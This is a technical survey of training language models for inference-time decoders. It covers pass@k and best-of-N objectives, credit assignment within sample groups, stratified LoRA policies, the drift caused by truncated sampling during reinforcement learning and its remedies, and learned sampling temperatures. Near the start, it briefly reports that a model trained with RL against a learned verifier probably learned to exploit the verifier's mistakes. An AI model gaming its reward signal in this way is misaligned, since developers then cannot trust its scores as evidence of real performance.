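Chow and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, on 12,000 problems from the MATH collection and tested it on another 500. The verifier was a second Gemma 2B that predicted whether a response was correct. Training for best-of-32 selection with this verifier raised best-of-32 accuracy from 26.8% to 30.8%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the verifier's scores did poorly, probably because the model learned to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

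Using the true reward to select responses during training raised pass@32 from 60.0% to 67.0%, while ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it slightly. The programming experiments used MBPP problems for training and HumanEval for testing. Training with the formula that uses only correct responses raised pass@16 from 61.6% to 67.1%, while ordinary training lowered it to 59.8%.

The pass@k results are better evidence for inference-aware training than the best-of-N results. The model that reached 30.8% with best-of-32 also improved from 22% to 26% when it gave a single response, so it gained about four points either way. It had become a better model in general, perhaps because selecting among 32 samples during training improved exploration. But training for a single response lowered pass@32 and pass@16, while training for the group raised both.

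The results were sensitive to the number of training samples. With 16 samples instead of 32, the variant that had reached 67.0% scored 58% on MATH pass@32, and both exact formulas scored 60%, no better than the untrained model. With 32 samples, the exact formulas did worse than the approximate method. Chow and colleagues suspect instability, since a single correct response to a hard problem can get a very large weight.

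### Distilling best-of-N into one sample

Best-of-N distillation has the opposite aim of removing the need to draw N responses at inference time. It trains the policy so that a single sample resembles the best of N samples from the original model. Meta used a simple version when it fine-tuned Llama 2 on the best of K responses. BOND, a baseline in the InfAlign experiments, is more elaborate.

Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, show that the output distribution of best-of-N solves the KL-penalised RLHF objective when the reward is the logarithm of the response's rank and the penalty coefficient β is 1/(N − 1). A larger N thus corresponds to a weaker penalty.

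A perfectly distilled model would also do well under best-of-N. If one of its samples is as good as the best of four from the original model, then the best of four of its samples is as good as the best of 16 from the original. But distillation can only teach the model selections that it could have made from the prompt alone. In the example with methods A and B, the policy that uses A with probability 0.6 solves 76% of problems in two checked attempts. If a developer fine-tunes it on the winners, it learns to use A about 65% of the time, because A wins slightly more often. One attempt then succeeds with probability 0.53. Repeated distillation could not raise this above 0.60, because knowing which method worked on one problem does not help with the next.

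Chow and colleagues found that fine-tuning Gemma 2B on the verifier's choice among 16 samples improved the model's best-of-N accuracy on MATH, but training for best-of-N improved it more. A developer who wants to serve one response per query still has reason to prefer distillation.

### Credit for one sample in a group

*Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Zheng et al., 2025) gives a method for any decoder that turns k samples into one result. Let f(y₁, …, yₖ) be the reward of that result. The direct policy gradient estimate multiplies f by the sum of ∇log π over all k samples, so every sample gets the same credit, including those that contributed nothing. The estimate is correct on average but very noisy.

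Their remedy is to give each sample the credit

Aᵢ = f(all k samples) − f(all samples except i)

This leave-one-out advantage measures how much sample i changed the result. The subtracted part does not depend on sample i, so subtracting it does not change the expected gradient.

For pass@k, f is the highest reward in the group. The best response gets credit equal to its reward minus the second-highest reward, and every other response gets 0. With right-or-wrong rewards, a response gets credit only if it is the only correct one. Exactly one of k samples is correct with probability k u (1 − u)ᵏ⁻¹, where u is the success rate, so on average this credit rule gives the same gradient as the formula for best-of-N with a perfect verifier.

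In majority voting, the model writes k solutions and the decoder returns the most common final answer. The decoder needs no verifier, but training still requires a way to tell which answers are right. A vote gets credit or blame only if removing it would change the expected result. If three of five samples agree on a wrong answer and the other two are right, removing one wrong vote creates a tie, and breaking the tie at random gives the right answer half the time. Each wrong vote therefore has an average advantage of −0.5, and each right vote has an advantage of 0.

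Majority voting does not reward variety the way pass@k does. No mixture of methods A and B gets the right answer by majority vote on more than 60% of problems, and always using A is optimal. This may be why training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for majority voting over four samples also improved its single-sample accuracy on the MATH training problems.

Tang and colleagues also tried subtracting the group's average advantage from each Aᵢ, which reduces noise but changes the objective. For pass@k, the expected gradient becomes that of pass@(k − 1), so a run with eight samples optimises pass@7 instead of pass@8, a small difference.

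The clearest results come from competitive programming. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on CodeContests, a set of about 13,000 problems, with k = 8. The table gives percentage scores on the CodeContests test problems.

| Algorithm | Objective | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | Single sample | 26.2 | 35.1 | 39.8 |
| Policy gradient | pass@8 | 20.6 | 41.7 | 51.8 |
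| PPO | Single sample | 24.9 | 34.6 | 41.1 |
| PPO | pass@8 | 21.2 | 41.4 | 51.0 |
| PPO | pass@8, average subtracted | 22.6 | 45.1 | 56.3 |

Training for eight samples lowered single-sample accuracy by two to six points but raised accuracy by up to 15 points when the decoder drew 100 samples. On the easy problems of TACO, another programming benchmark, the basic policy gradient lowered pass@1 by only 0.3 points and raised pass@10 by 8.7 points.

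The MATH results were weaker. Training for pass@4 gave the 8-billion-parameter model a slight advantage in pass@4 on the training problems, but ordinary training did about as well on the test problems. However, ordinary training began to reduce pass@16 and pass@64 as it went on.

### Averaging over subsets

With the leave-one-out method, the number of training samples has to equal k. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, remove this restriction. Their method draws n samples, considers every possible subset of k, and averages the results. If c of the n samples are correct, the average over subsets is an unbiased estimate of pass@k:

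1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of subsets that contain no correct response.

The same counting gives a reward for each sample. A correct response gets k/n, and a wrong one gets k/n multiplied by the chance that k − 1 of the other samples, chosen at random, include a correct response. If n = 16, k = 4 and two responses are correct, each correct response gets 0.25 and each wrong one gets 0.093. With eight correct responses, the wrong ones get 0.231, which leaves little difference in reward to learn from. With more than 12, every subset of four contains a correct response, so any wrong ones also get 0.25.

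The version used in the experiments applies the leave-one-out calculation within each subset to reduce noise. The method also handles graded rewards, such as the share of software tests that a program passes. The next table compares ordinary training (k = 1) with training for k = 8, both using 16 samples per prompt. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles, and the researchers used the easier ones.

| Model and task | pass@1, trained with k = 1 | pass@1, trained with k = 8 | pass@16, trained with k = 1 | pass@16, trained with k = 8 |
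|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, MATH | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, programming | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, programming | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0 | 26.7 | 8.2 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3 | 29.7 | 8.0 | 43.1 |

Of four models trained on mathematics and programming with k = 1, 2, 4 and 8, each was the best when the decoder drew the number of samples it was trained for, which is good evidence that the weights adapted to the decoder. Training with a larger k can be too noisy. The method of Tang and colleagues with k = 16 targets pass@16 directly, but on programming Gemma 2 9B reached only 66.4% with it, compared with 71.9% with subsets of eight.

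*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) criticises these estimators because they can overestimate advantages. In the subset version, no response gets a negative advantage, since removing a sample can never increase the highest reward. The paper proposes an estimator whose advantages average zero, to make training more stable.

### One response from each of several policies

Independent samples from a single policy often repeat each other. If a policy spreads its probability evenly over five kinds of solution, five samples include all five kinds only 3.84% of the time. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano, 2026) trains k policies together and takes one response from each. The policies share a frozen language model, and each has its own LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the model.

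The training objective has no term that explicitly rewards variety. For each prompt, the program picks one correct response at random and gives it the advantage 1 − m/k, where m is the number of correct responses, and gives the other responses 0. A policy therefore learns most from problems that the other policies fail to solve, and it tends to specialise in them. The decoder also changes and now takes exactly one response from each policy, but it has no trainable parameters.

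The table compares five stratified policies with a single policy that had the same training rule and five samples per prompt.

| Task | Single, pass@1 | Stratified, pass@1 | Single, pass@5 | Stratified, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 93.4 | 32.5 | 95.5 | 99.7 |
| Knights and knaves (logic puzzles) | 56.8 | 39.8 | 90.6 | 93.2 |
| Sudoku, 4 × 4 | 40.9 | 34.6 | 74.2 | 80.3 |
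| GSM-Symbolic (word problems) | 52.1 | 56.6 | 85.5 | 90.4 |

Five adapters have five times as many trainable weights as one. To test whether this explains the gain, Mahajan and colleagues trained a single adapter of the same total size. On Sudoku it scored 74.2%, the same as the smaller single adapter. On the logic puzzles it scored 92.5%, so most of the apparent gain there could come from the extra weights. Choosing one of the five adapters at random for each response gave worse results than taking one response from each adapter. On three of the four tasks, it also did worse than a single policy.

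The Sudoku policies specialised. When each gave its most probable answer, 44.0% of the problems were solved by exactly one policy and 6.0% by all five. Five policies trained separately, each for a fifth of the steps, did worse than the jointly trained group, although the short training may have held them back.

The gain depends on the training rule. With the leave-one-out advantage, the gain on Sudoku averaged 2.5 points instead of 6.1, and in one of three runs it was 0.8. On word problems, the single policy collapsed late in training in two of three runs, and the table uses its scores from before the collapse. The experiments used language models with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, and a two-layer network for the arithmetic, so we don't yet know how much a far stronger model would gain.

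### The cost in single-sample accuracy

Most of the experiments above show a lower pass@1, which is a loss for anyone who reads only one response. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) traces this loss to the weights that all prompts share, because improving the model on one prompt can make it worse on another. Training for pass@k gives hard prompts more influence, and pass@1 falls when the updates for those prompts make the model worse on easier ones. The two objectives need not conflict when there is no such interference.

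*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) examines the reverse case, training that raises pass@1. It treats a model as a mixture of strategies shared by all prompts, much like methods A and B, and proves that once the strategies specialise, every update that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on some prompt. In the opening example, using A every time instead of with probability 0.6 raises pass@1 from 0.52 to 0.60 but lowers the success rate on problems that need B from 0.4 to 0. If the hardest prompts suffer such losses, the untrained model's pass@k overtakes the trained model's at some large k.

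The theorem concerns individual prompts, so average pass@k can still improve over a wide range of k. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), ordinary GRPO raised the average score of Qwen3-1.7B on five benchmarks from 19.2% to 42.6% with one sample and from 62.7% to 69.4% with 32. The paper's own method reached 46.6% and 73.9%. These figures come from one training run. GRPO's advantage over the untrained model shrank from 23 points with one sample to 7 with 32, so the untrained model might still overtake it with many more samples.

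*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) offers another explanation for such reversals. Some problems have correct solutions that the original model rarely finds, and training may remove these solutions before sampling them often enough to reinforce them. In three runs on Omni-MATH, a method that anchors training to the original model improved both pass@1 and success with many samples over ordinary GRPO.

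Developers can also change the objective during training. Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then with k = 1. The final model matched ordinary training on pass@1 and beat it at every larger k they tested. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, where ordinary training had stalled, even training with k = 8 throughout raised pass@1 more than eightfold. A lower pass@1 is common, but it can therefore be avoided on at least some tasks. A later section discusses whether such training teaches the model anything new or only sharpens what it could already do.

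### Easy prompts and very hard ones

Training for pass@k gives little signal on problems that the model usually solves. With the leave-one-out advantage and eight samples, a problem produces an update only when exactly one sample is correct. This happens 39% of the time at a success rate of 1/8, 3% of the time at 0.5, and less than one time in a million at 0.9.

Tang and colleagues saw this with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Its pass@4 on the MATH training problems was already about 90%, and training for pass@4 had no clear advantage over ordinary training. On HARP, which has harder problems, training for pass@4 improved pass@4 on the training problems much more than ordinary training did. Training for pass@k also makes fewer and smaller updates, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, so it gains more pass@k for a given KL divergence. But in a fixed number of steps, ordinary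 training can move the model further and sometimes reach a higher pass@k.

Averaging over subsets makes better use of the samples, but it cannot restore a signal that the objective itself lacks. The advantage that Mahajan and colleagues use does change the objective. If all the responses come from one policy, it maximises

pass@2 / 2 + pass@3 / 3 + … + pass@k / k

For k = 5 and a success rate of 0.9, this multiplies the ordinary gradient by 0.111, compared with 0.0005 for pass@5 alone. On Sudoku and the logic puzzles, the stratified policies scored more than four points higher with this advantage than with leave-one-out.

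At the other extreme, no choice of advantage helps if every sampled response is wrong. If the success rate on a problem is 0.001, a group of 16 responses contains a correct one only 1.6% of the time. Training for pass@k can still help indirectly by keeping the policy's responses varied. Gemma 2 9B found at least one correct solution to 84% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles during training for pass@8, and to 12% during training for pass@1.

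### Imperfect verifiers

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k samples is correct. Unit tests and proof checkers come close to finding a correct sample whenever there is one, but a learned verifier may not. The untrained Gemma 2B had a correct response among its 32 samples for 60.0% of the MATH problems, but its verifier picked a correct one for only 26.8%.

An imperfect verifier changes what training should aim for. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct response and 10% of the wrong ones, and the decoder returns one of the accepted responses at random. If the model's success rate on a problem is 0.1, pass@32 is 0.97, but the decoder returns a correct answer with probability of about 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.09) = 0.53. Raising the success rate to 0.2 increases pass@32 only slightly, to above 0.99, but raises the chance of a correct final answer to about 0.71. Because pass@32 is already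 near 1, training for it would neglect an improvement that users would notice.

In experiments by Chow and colleagues, training with the learned verifier gave the best accuracy when that verifier also chose the final response, but it did not significantly improve pass@k. Training with the true reward improved pass@k, but accuracy was substantially worse when the learned verifier chose the response. A developer should therefore train with the verifier that will select the responses, and expect to retrain if it changes.

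More variety can lower accuracy when a learned verifier selects the response. Chow and colleagues found that the best sampling temperature for pass@k rises with the number of samples. With the learned verifier, lower temperatures usually gave better results, and at higher temperatures accuracy fell as N grew, because the added randomness gave the verifier more chances to make a mistake. Using larger Gemma models, with 9 billion parameters, to both write and judge the responses reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

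## Truncated sampling during reinforcement learning

A developer can include a decoder in training by using it to generate the training responses. Several recent systems do this with top-p truncation, mainly to keep very improbable tokens out of the responses. Unless the training program also differentiates the truncated distribution, this creates a sampler mismatch, which moves the weights in a direction unrelated to which responses were good.

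### A drift without information

Suppose the policy gives four possible next tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Top-p sampling at p = 0.8 keeps the first two, rescales their probabilities to 0.625 and 0.375, and sets the other two to 0.

Each update multiplies the gradient of the sampled token's log-probability by the response's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average. The gradient with respect to each logit is 1 minus the token's probability for the sampled token, and the negative of the token's probability for every other token. Drawing the first token therefore moves the logits in proportion to (0.5, −0.3, −0.15, −0.05), and drawing the second moves them in proportion to (−0.5, 0.7, −0.15, −0.05).

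Now give every response the same advantage c, so that the rewards carry no information about which token was better. Over many truncated samples, the average movement of the logits is proportional to

c · (0.125, 0.075, −0.15, −0.05)

This average is c times the difference between the sampler's distribution and the policy, so it is zero under exact sampling, where the two are equal. With truncation, a positive c pulls the policy towards the sampler, while a negative c pushes it away and raises the two removed tokens relative to the others. The sampler never draws those tokens, so they never receive a low reward that could bring them back down.

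The usual correction for sampling from the wrong distribution is to multiply each sample by an importance ratio, which is its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the sampler. In the example, this ratio is 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8 for the first token and 0.3 / 0.375 = 0.8 for the second, so the drift shrinks to 0.8 of its size and keeps its direction. Wang and colleagues prove that no nonzero weighting of the sampled tokens can cancel the drift, because the missing tokens never appear in the sample. In their experiments, truncation kept 99% of the probability on average, so the ratios had almost no effect. By default, the generation program vLLM returns probabilities from before truncation, which makes the ratio 1 and removes even this small correction.

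Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, split the expected update at any point in a response into two parts:

E[R] · E[s] + Cov(R, s)

Here R is the advantage, s is the gradient of the sampled token's log-probability, and all averages are over the sampler. The covariance is the learning signal, because only this part depends on which token led to which reward. The other part, the drift, has the same form as training the policy to imitate the sampler. They argue that imitating a fixed model does no harm. But the sampler in reinforcement learning is a biased copy of the policy and changes with it, so the errors can accumulate.

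### Why the drift survives within a group

The advantages in a group of responses sum to zero, so the drift might seem to cancel. It does not, because many training programs give every token the same weight, and long responses then count for more than short ones. What matters is the length-weighted average, which Wang and colleagues call the net advantage:

N = Σ LᵢAᵢ / Σ Lᵢ

where Lᵢ is the length of response i and Aᵢ its advantage. Take two correct responses of 200 tokens and two wrong ones of 600 tokens. The advantages are 0.5 and −0.5, and N is −0.25. Long responses do fail more often in practice, partly because some reach the length limit before giving an answer.

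How the developer treats responses that reach the limit can reverse the sign of N. Suppose the two long responses reached the limit, and the developer leaves them out of the update but still counts them as zeros in the group's average reward. Only the correct responses remain in the update, each with an advantage of 0.5, so N becomes +0.5.

Some drift remains even when N is zero. Wrong responses tend to pass through points where the policy is less confident, and truncation distorts its distribution more at those points. As a result, the push away from the sampler after wrong responses is stronger than the pull towards it after correct ones.

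### The sign law

Wang and colleagues prove which way the drift moves the policy's entropy. They call a sampler μ sharper than the policy π if the ratio μ(v)/π(v) never falls as π(v) rises. Top-k, top-p and temperatures below 1 all meet this condition. A temperature above 1 gives a flatter sampler, for which the ratio never rises. To measure the difference, let H be the policy's entropy and define

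u(v) = π(v) · (log π(v) + H)

δ = E_μ[u] − E_π[u]

With a small learning rate η and a constant advantage c, the expected change in entropy is approximately

−η · c · δ

By the sign law, δ is positive for every sharper sampler and negative for every flatter one, unless the policy is uniform or the sampler matches it. Under truncation, a positive advantage therefore lowers entropy and a negative one raises it.

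In the example, H is 1.14 and δ is 0.048. A large update with ηc = 1 lowers the entropy to 1.09, and one with ηc = −1 raises it to 1.19. The positive update reduces the combined probability of the last two tokens from 0.20 to 0.17, while the negative one raises it to 0.24. If the sampler always keeps the top two tokens, the next drift grows with the probability the sampler removes, so pulling the policy towards the sampler weakens later pulls, while pushing it away strengthens later pushes. In a simplified model of top-k sampling, the paper proves that a constant push spreads the policy out in a finite time, whereas a constant pull slows down indefinitely. Top-p limits the drift per step because it never removes more than 1 − p of the probability.

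### Replaying the sampling mask

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a remedy. DeepSeek truncates sampling during training so that extremely improbable tokens do not become targets of optimisation. Its generation program stores a sampling mask, which records the tokens that truncation kept at each step. The training program applies the same mask to the current policy by setting the probability of every removed token to zero and rescaling the rest before it computes the gradient.

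In the example, drawing the first token now moves the logits in proportion to (0.375, −0.375, 0, 0), and drawing the second moves them in proportion to (−0.625, 0.625, 0, 0). The program draws the first token with probability 0.625 and the second with probability 0.375, so the updates average to zero when the advantage is constant. DeepSeek found that top-p sampling with mask replay kept the model's language consistent during training.

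Microsoft AI (2026) used the same method to train its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, with top-p at 0.97. When the update included tokens outside the mask, training diverged within a few steps, even though a top-p of 0.97 removes at most 3% of the probability at each token. One possible reason is that Microsoft made five gradient updates between refreshes of the model that generated the responses. Wang and colleagues found that four updates per batch, with PPO's usual limits on each, increased the effect of truncation sevenfold. A higher p would have allowed more exploration, but the masks would have been larger and slower to move between machines.

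According to Wang and colleagues, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 and Cognition's SWE-1.7, both from 2026, also replay the mask. Mask replay removes only the drift. The learning signal can still raise or lower entropy, so developers may need a separate way to control it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a training program that ignores any token whose probability has changed too much since generation. The program has separate limits for positive and negative advantages, and adjusts them when entropy leaves its normal range. Microsoft AI likewise adjusted a limit on the size of its updates to keep entropy near 0.3.

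### Entropy in a 2-billion-parameter model

To test the sign law, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B on competition mathematics problems with a limit of 2,048 tokens. About 30% of responses reached the limit. The truncated sampler applied top-k 20 and then top-p 0.95. One group of runs excluded unfinished responses from the update, which made N about +0.30, and another counted them as wrong, which made N about −0.08. The table shows how fast entropy changed over 15 steps, in thousandths of a nat (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural) per step.

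| Sampling and update | Unfinished responses excluded | Unfinished responses count as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated sampling, full distribution in the update | −9.4 | +11.9 |
| Truncated sampling, truncated distribution in the update | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| Exact sampling | −0.4 | −1.1 |

The signs agree with the theory, and the effect nearly disappears when the sampler and the update use the same distribution. Sampling at temperature 1.2 without applying that temperature in the update reversed both signs, as the law predicts for a flatter sampler. Importance ratios removed only 2% of the difference between the two ways of treating unfinished responses.

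In longer runs that counted unfinished responses as wrong, the drift reduced held-out accuracy from 45.8% to 28.1% after 25 steps and to zero after 50. When the update used the truncated distribution, accuracy reached 69.2% after 100 steps. Choosing the baseline so that N was always zero delayed the rise in entropy by only 17 or 18 steps, because drift remains after wrong responses.

The opposite drift was much less harmful. The runs that excluded unfinished responses ended with very low entropy (about 0.07), but their accuracy after 100 steps still averaged 65%. A developer could therefore train with a mismatch for some time without noticing it. The size of the effect also depends on the model. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's entropy moved in the same directions, but only about an eighth as much.

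### Accuracy in a 9-billion-parameter model

The larger experiment began from step 20 of an earlier run, which had trained a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model, MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B, with truncated sampling and no correction. Wang and colleagues trained several copies of the model from this point, called the fork, for ten more steps under different conditions. Unfinished responses counted as wrong, and long correct ones lost some reward. The results are averages over four runs per condition. The benchmark column averages scores on MATH-500, AMC23 and two years of AIME.

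| Condition after the fork | Held-out accuracy | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated sampling, uncorrected | 75.3% | 56.4% |
| Truncated sampling, net advantage set to zero | 83.5% | 67.6% |
| Truncated sampling, truncated distribution in the update | 84.2% | 66.4% |
| Exact sampling | 84.0% | 66.6% |

The model's held-out accuracy at the fork was 78.7%. Ten more uncorrected steps lowered it, while every alternative raised it. Using the truncated distribution in the update led to accuracy 8.8 points higher than no correction, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 15.1 points.

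Part of that advantage may come from undoing earlier damage as well as preventing more, because every copy had already gone through 20 uncorrected steps. The accuracy at the fork also comes from a single evaluation with a standard error of about 2.4 points. A developer therefore can't infer from the 8.8 points how much a run would gain from having the correction from the start. The 2B runs are better evidence on that because they began from the released model.

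### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to sample without truncation. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, turned off top-p because importance ratios are valid only if the sampler can produce every token that the policy can. The drawback is that improbable tokens enter the training responses. If truncation would have removed 1% of the probability at each step, a 1,000-token response contains about ten tokens that it would have excluded. The 9B model trained equally well with these tokens, but responses in that experiment had at most 8,192 tokens, while MAI-Thinking-1's could reach 128,000.

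Score centering, Marek and Ryabinin's method, subtracts the sampler's average gradient from the gradient of each sampled token. In the example, the movement for the first token is (0.5, −0.3, −0.15, −0.05). Subtracting the average, (0.125, 0.075, −0.15, −0.05), leaves (0.375, −0.375, 0, 0), which is the movement under mask replay. Wang and colleagues prove that the two methods always produce the same movement for truncated samplers. Score centering corrects the drift only if the generation program records post-truncation probabilities.

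Marek and Ryabinin developed score centering for other kinds of mismatch, such as a generation program that stores numbers with very low precision, and did not test it with truncation. With a 30-billion-parameter model and a severely imprecise sampler, score centering reached 30% training accuracy, compared with 12% for the best method that used importance ratios alone. With milder imprecision, the model trained well without any correction. Recording the full distribution for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens would take about 20 terabytes, so Marek and Ryabinin recorded only the 128 most probable tokens at each step and estimated the rest from the policy. This estimate is unnecessary for a truncated sampler that keeps at most 128 tokens.

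Dividing the training program's logits by the sampling temperature corrects for that temperature, and most programs already do this. At temperature 0.5, the example's sampler draws from the distribution (0.685, 0.247, 0.062, 0.007), and dividing the logits by 0.5 gives the update the same distribution. In the 2B experiments, this removed 98% of the effect of sampling at temperature 0.7. Exact importance ratios would also remove the drift from temperature, because every token can still be sampled, but in practice developers limit very large ratios, which brings back some of the drift.

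The remedies also differ in which decoder the weights learn to serve.

| Remedy | Decoder that the update improves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sampling | Exact sampling | Improbable tokens in training responses |
| Mask replay | Truncated sampling | Storing and moving the masks |
| Score centering after truncation | Truncated sampling | Recording the sampler's probabilities |
| Temperature in the update | Sampling at that temperature | One extra division |

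A developer who can change only the advantages can instead shift them slightly, recomputing the shift for every batch so that the drift's expected effect on entropy is zero. When Wang and colleagues did this, the 2B model reached 70.4% after 100 steps, about the same as when the update used the truncated distribution. The shift controls entropy, but the update still differentiates the full distribution, so it is not the correct gradient for any single decoder.

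### How common the mismatch is

Of the 55 entries in the survey by Wang and colleagues that disclose how they sampled training responses, seven (13%) used sampling settings that the update did not correct for. Five of these truncated the sampling distribution, and two used a temperature that the update did not apply. Importance ratios did not count as a correction. Few reports on large models disclose these settings, so the 13% figure may not apply to commercial training.

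Developers can easily introduce the mismatch by accident. Of the 19 training programs in the survey, 11 have no correction for truncation, four correct for it automatically, three have a correction that is off by default, and one will not run with top-p below 1. Most programs do not truncate by default, so the problem usually begins when a developer turns truncation on. But ROLL samples by default at temperature 0.95 with top-p 0.7 and top-k 50, and corrects for none of them. In Megatron-LM, the generation software appears to take top-k from the model's configuration file when the developer does not set it.

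The survey also cites a test by the developers of TRL, an open-source training library, who trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 300 steps. The final entropy was 3.63 with truncation and importance ratios, 0.69 with a top-p of 1, and 0.54 with truncation and an update that used the truncated distribution. Each figure comes from a single run, but the first is so much higher than the others that chance is an unlikely explanation.

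### Numerical differences between programs

The mismatch between generation and training software, mentioned earlier, is a separate problem that occurs even when the decoder settings match. It arises because the two programs round numbers and order their calculations differently. It is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some parts of the network for each token, because a tiny difference can send a token through different parts.

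Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, express the importance ratio for this mismatch as

p / q = p + (1 − p) · exp(ε)

where p is the training program's probability for the sampled token, q is the generation program's, and ε is the difference between their log-odds. In a mixture-of-experts model, the median of ε was zero whether or not the model was confident in the token. A few values were enormous, however: exp(ε) averaged about 7 but its square averaged 9.2 million. The ratios therefore correct the average but make the update extremely noisy, and Yu and colleagues cap them, with a lower cap for tokens in which the model is more confident.

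With truncation, by contrast, every token that the sampler keeps has an importance ratio of at most 1, so capping large ratios does nothing, and the removed tokens never appear. Delay between generation and training also causes a mismatch, because the weights change in the meantime. In a small simulation, Wang and colleagues found that importance ratios corrected for the delay but not for the drift caused by truncation.

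Large systems therefore combine several remedies. Microsoft AI ran both programs at the same 16-bit precision. It also recorded which parts of the network each token had used, then reused those parts and the sampling mask in training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes reusing the same parts of the network, and adds a rule that drops poor responses if the policy has moved too far from the one that produced them.

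### Training for a truncated decoder

Mask replay is a form of inference-aware training that fits the weights to a truncated decoder but does not optimise the decoder. Microsoft AI fixed p at 0.97 to balance exploration against the overhead of moving masks, and did not use the reward to adjust it.

The update also treats each mask as fixed, so it does not account for how changing the weights would move tokens into or out of the mask. Training can directly lower a bad token's probability only while the token is inside the mask and the sampler can still draw it. The remaining probability is harmless to users who sample with the same truncation, but not necessarily to those who turn truncation off. If 1% of the probability lies outside the mask at each step, a 100-token response sampled without truncation has a 63% chance of containing at least one token from outside the mask. Not all of these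 tokens would be mistakes, but they were not tested during training.

Microsoft AI ran most of its benchmarks for MAI-Thinking-1 at temperature 1 and top-p 0.97, the same truncation as in training, so the scores do not show how well the model works with other settings. Wang and colleagues also used the truncated sampler for all their 9B evaluations. Some indirect evidence suggests that the risk of poor performance with other settings is small. After 100 steps, the 2B models trained with the truncated distribution had a full-distribution entropy of 0.21 to 0.26, about the same as models trained with exact sampling, so probability had not built up among the removed tokens.

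The 9B results also show little evidence that the weights benefited from adapting to truncation. With the truncated decoder, the model trained for truncation scored 84.2%, and the model trained for exact sampling scored 84.0%. Ten steps may be too few for a difference to appear, but so far the measured benefit of mask replay comes from removing the drift.

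## Learning the sampling temperature

In the training runs in the previous section, developers picked the decoder settings by hand. Several systems built since 2024 learn these settings instead, mostly by adding a small network that predicts a temperature as the language model generates text. Most leave the language model's weights frozen. One trains both the weights and the temperature network for the same reward, which makes it the clearest case of joint optimisation in the strict sense.

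The toy model from the first section shows what a learned temperature could gain. Its only correct response is "B y", where B has probability 0.4 as the first token and y has probability 0.9 after B. No fixed temperature raises the chance of "B y" noticeably above 0.36. A decoder that uses a very high temperature for the first token and a very low one for the second raises the probability of B to almost 0.5 and that of y to almost 1, so it produces "B y" almost half the time. It cannot do better, because changing the temperature never changes which token ranks first. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) shows this for classifiers. The small network in trainable greedy decoding could change the ranking because it altered the model's hidden state.

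### AutoDeco

*The End of Manual Decoding* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoDeco, a method developed at Tencent AI Lab and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. AutoDeco adds two small networks, called heads, to an existing model. At each step, one head computes a temperature from the model's last hidden state, and the other computes a top-p threshold from the hidden state and that temperature. Training changes only the heads, which remain in use after training and add 1–2% to generation time.

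Ordinary top-p truncation removes tokens abruptly, so no gradient reaches the threshold. During training, AutoDeco replaces it with a soft mask. The program divides the logits by the predicted temperature, sorts the resulting probabilities from largest to smallest, and computes the running total c at each token. It then multiplies each probability by

m = exp(−30 · max(0, c − P))

where P is the predicted threshold, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

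The four tokens from the previous section have probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, with running totals 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 and 1. At P = 0.8, the mask is 1 for the first two tokens, 0.011 for the third and 0.002 for the fourth. The probabilities become 0.624, 0.374, 0.002 and almost 0, compared with 0.625, 0.375, 0 and 0 under ordinary top-p. Raising P to 0.85 increases the third token's probability from 0.002 to 0.009, so if the training text contains that token, the gradient update raises P.

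The soft mask approximates ordinary top-p poorly when the threshold falls between two running totals. At P = 0.7, ordinary top-p keeps the second token because the first alone does not reach the threshold. The published formula gives the second token a mask of exp(−3), or about 0.05, so its final probability is 0.03 instead of 0.375. The heads therefore learn under a stricter decoder than ordinary top-p.

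### What cross-entropy teaches the heads

The loss is the cross-entropy of the masked distribution on reference tokens. The researchers sampled solutions to mathematics problems from the four models in the study and kept the correct ones as references. With this setup, training needs only about 6,000 examples and 400 steps, but a decoder that achieves a low loss is not necessarily a good one.

Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted distribution matches the distribution of the data. If the solutions were sampled from the same model at temperature 0.6 and none were discarded, the best constant temperature under this loss would be 0.6, even if another temperature gave more accurate answers, and the heads would learn to copy the decoder that produced the data.

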